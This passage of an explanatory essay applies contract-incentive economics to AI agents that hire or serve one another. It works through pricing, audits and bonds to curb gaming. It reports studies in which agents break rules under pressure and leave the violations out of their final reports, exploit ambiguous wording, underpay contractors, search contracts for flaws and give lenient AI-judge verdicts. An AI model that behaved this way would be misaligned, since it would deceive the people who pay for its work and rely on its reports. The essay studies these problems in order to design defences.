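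Payers can misuse their control too. In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) simulated a labour market in which AI agents hired one another. The payer's agent owed the contractor half the agreed price and, after inspecting the work, decided how much of the rest to pay. It underpaid for 14% of adequate work. Some of the underpayment was probably bad judgement, because payment was only weakly correlated with quality (0.16) among middling-to-poor work.

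### What software makes easier for the payer

An AI judge can score every conversation for very little money, whereas a proper test of the American training programme took years and cost millions. But adding more cheap scores doesn't necessarily catch the errors in the first ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that cheaper judges made errors in the same places as more expensive ones. A contractor that finds one of these shared errors can keep exploiting it, so the payer still needs to check a random sample with a better measure. The payer could then use the results to run Courty and Marschke's correlation test every month.

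Logs help most against breach. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in simulated workplaces where the agent could finish its task only by breaking a rule. When the software pressed the agents to finish, they broke the rule in 43.6% of runs if it was written in an internal document and in 8.5% if the user stated it in the instructions. Nearly all the agents that broke a document's rule had already displayed that rule. Their final reports often left out the violation, but the tool logs recorded it.

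A payer should therefore keep its own logs and put the important terms in the agent's instructions, not just in an attached contract. Logs are less useful against parking, because a half-hearted attempt and a failure despite real effort can look alike unless the payer knows how a similar request turned out elsewhere.

The Work Programme had nine prices, while software could price every request separately. Agents could amend a clause overnight, whereas the American programme took most of a decade to move its main check from the exit day to 13 weeks later. But if the payer cuts the price whenever the contractor finds a cheaper method, the contractor does better to hide its savings. Fixing prices for a month at a time would leave the contractor some reward for improving.

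### Copies, shared models and fast searches

A government that hired 100 job centres got 100 sets of managers, and some of them resisted the incentive to game. A payer that hires 100 copies of one model may get something closer to a single decision. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often AI forecasters made mistakes on the same questions. If the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ, then N agents carry as much independent information as

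N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.68 within a model, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Across models it was 0.40, which makes ten worth about 2.2.

Nobody has measured the same correlation for gaming. If it is similar, a payer can't rely on honest contractors to offset dishonest ones, but fixing one clause could stop many contractors from gaming at once. The market's rules may also matter. In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), agents overwhelmingly made the same choice on the first day, but whether they kept making it depended on prices, capacities and ratings.

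Hiring agents from several companies may not make their behavior much more varied. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two strong models from different companies behaved more alike than two weak ones from the same company. Any test for excessive agreement needs a fair baseline, because models will agree on an easy question without copying each other. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the choice of baseline affects whether their agreement looks excessive.

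The evidence on judges is also mixed. AI judges share errors with the models they assess, which suggests that a contractor and its evaluator should not run on the same model. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 was lenient towards another Claude model's failures and GPT-6 Sol was lenient towards GPT-4o's, but GPT-5 mini was harder on GPT-4o. The comparison included only two contractors, so bias towards a judge's own model family is hard to separate from differences in ability.

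Tax advisers have long searched rules for profitable readings, but AI agents make the search much cheaper. In October 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had two agents search 2,849 smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. None had a known flaw. Each agent found two flaws, worth $3,694 in all, and GPT-5's search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. That left little profit, and exploiting the flaws would have been theft. But a lawyer would charge far more than $1.22 to read a contract, and a search that cheap makes even small clauses worth checking.

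Models can also exploit ordinary wording. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, told models to keep as many objects as they could while complying with users' requests. When a user asked for "some", Llama 3.1 70B handed over exactly one in 318 of 480 trials, though when asked separately it always answered that the user wanted more than one. Other models handed over more. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, report that a model found an apparently new way to reduce US tax. Payers can also use models to search a contract for loopholes before they sign it.

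### Professional norms and training

The incentive argument failed to predict the behaviour of at least one group, the Texas caseworkers who favoured applicants with poor prospects. *What Do Bureaucrats Do?* (1996) suggests that the awards may have served mainly to counteract that preference. Training might similarly give a model preferences that run against its incentives. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations in 80 runs of Li and colleagues' test. In Sajja and Zimmermann's catering experiment, instructions against breach made breaches much rarer.

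The comparison also suggests where restraint may fail. Agencies in the same American programme timed exit dates, perhaps because staff saw less harm in moving a date than in turning away a poor applicant. A model might refuse to falsify a medical record but close a customer's ticket early. Newer models do not reliably behave better, as Li and colleagues found that violations rose in four model families and fell in five.

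Unlike a caseworker, who can stay late with a difficult client, an agent can't exceed the computing budget its owner sets. Competition could weaken restraint further. Liu and colleagues' market regularly removed its poorest agent and copied its richest, and if gaming is profitable, such a market will copy the agents that game. Instructions to be honest didn't consistently reduce payment problems in that market.

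An experiment could separate the model's restraint from the firm's. Researchers would first swap the model while keeping the prompts and budget fixed, then change the budget while keeping the model. If gaming changes mainly with the model, the restraint comes from the model's training. If it changes mainly with the budget, payers should worry more about the firm.

### Redrafting a clause between two agents

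Suppose a shop's agent pays a contractor agent $1 for each customer request it resolves. One month there are 700 easy requests, which cost the contractor $0.20 each to handle and which it resolves 95% of the time, and 300 hard ones, which cost $2 each and which it resolves half the time. The contractor makes $525 on the easy requests and loses $450 on the hard ones. It earns $75 if it works on every request, and $525 if it parks the hard ones by making no effort to resolve them.

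**The shop can raise the price of hard requests.** The contractor breaks even on a hard request at $2 ÷ 0.5 = $4 per resolution. If the shop pays $5 for hard requests alone, its bill comes to $1,415 and the contractor's profit to $675, so the contractor earns more by serving everyone than by parking the hard requests.

**Take labelling away from both parties.** Each easy request that the contractor labels as hard earns it another $3.80 on average. If it relabels all 700, the bill rises to $4,075. The shop's agent has the opposite temptation, since it saves $2 on average by labelling a hard request as easy, provided the contractor doesn't notice and park it. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the value of each task with a formula:

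price = markup × reference model's cost ÷ reference model's success rate.

The contractor can't raise this price by inflating its own costs, and it keeps whatever it saves. With the example's figures and a markup of 1.25, the formula gives $5 for a hard request and $0.26 for an easy one. The shop could therefore try to negotiate the easy price down, but the example keeps it at $1.

Running the reference model on all 1,000 requests would cost $740, as much as the work itself. Instead, an outside firm could label each request from the customer's first message, before the contractor sees it. If a small model does this for one cent a request, the labels cost $10. To keep them accurate, the firm runs the reference model on copies of 50 random requests for about $37 and pays a person $2 to check each result. The total is about $147. These unit costs, like those below, are assumptions.

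**Paying for honest handovers.** The 50% success rate may hide large differences. Suppose 200 of the hard requests have a 70% chance of success and 100 have only a 10% chance. At $5 per resolution, the contractor makes an average of $1.50 on each of the 200 and loses an average of $1.50 on each of the 100, so it leaves those 100 waiting. Serving them would be profitable only at a price above $20 per resolution. The shop could instead pay $0.25 for each request the contractor promptly passes to the shop's staff. The contractor earns more than that by serving any of the other requests, so it has no reason to hand those over too.

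The shop needs to audit claims of success, because a contractor that has tried and failed may still claim success to collect the whole price. With a $40 penalty, the shop must catch just over 11% of false claims on hard requests and 2.4% on easy ones to make lying unprofitable. If the auditor recognises 80% of the false claims it inspects, inspecting 15% of hard claims and 4% of easy ones is enough. That takes about 48 inspections at $2 each, or about $95. If the auditor recognised only a fifth of the false claims it inspected, the rate in the title of *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges, the shop would have to inspect 56% of hard claims.

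The contractor also posts a $2,400 bond, enough to cover the expected penalties if it faked every claim. At 1% a month, the bond costs it $24. If the auditor wrongly rejected one in 20 of the honest claims it inspected, the contractor would lose about $100 more, so the clause needs an appeal process.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes a third-party gate that releases payment only when an agent proves it has met formally written terms. Such a gate could check that the label came first and that the bond is in place. It couldn't prove that customers got useful help, so the auditor still has to ask some of them.

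The shop should review the price once the contractor hands over the 100 hardest requests, and can then cut the price for hard requests to $4. The contractor would still make $0.80 on each remaining hard request, which is more than the handover fee. Later reviews may allow further cuts. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that starting with little computing and using more only after a failure cut GPT-5.6 Sol's costs by 17.4% on one set of tasks and raised its success rate from 83.0% to 88.6%.

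| Clause | Requests resolved | Shop's bill | Contractor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 for every request | 665 | $665 | $525 |
| $5 for hard requests, contractor labels them | 815 | $4,075 | $3,335 |
| $5 for hard requests, outside labels | 815 | $1,562 | $675 |
| Handover fee added | 805 | $1,537 | $850 |
| Audits and bond added | 805 | $1,632 | $826 |
| Hard price cut to $4 | 805 | $1,492 | $686 |

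The second and third rows assume that the contractor serves every hard request. The bills leave out the cost of the shop's own staff, who must handle any requests the contractor parks or hands over.

The final clause yields 140 more resolved requests than the flat price for another $827, or about $5.90 each. A shop that values a resolution at less than that should keep the $1 price and send the hard requests to its staff from the start. Each extra resolution costs less at larger volumes, because the sample used to check the labels need not grow. At 10,000 requests a month, it would cost about $5.
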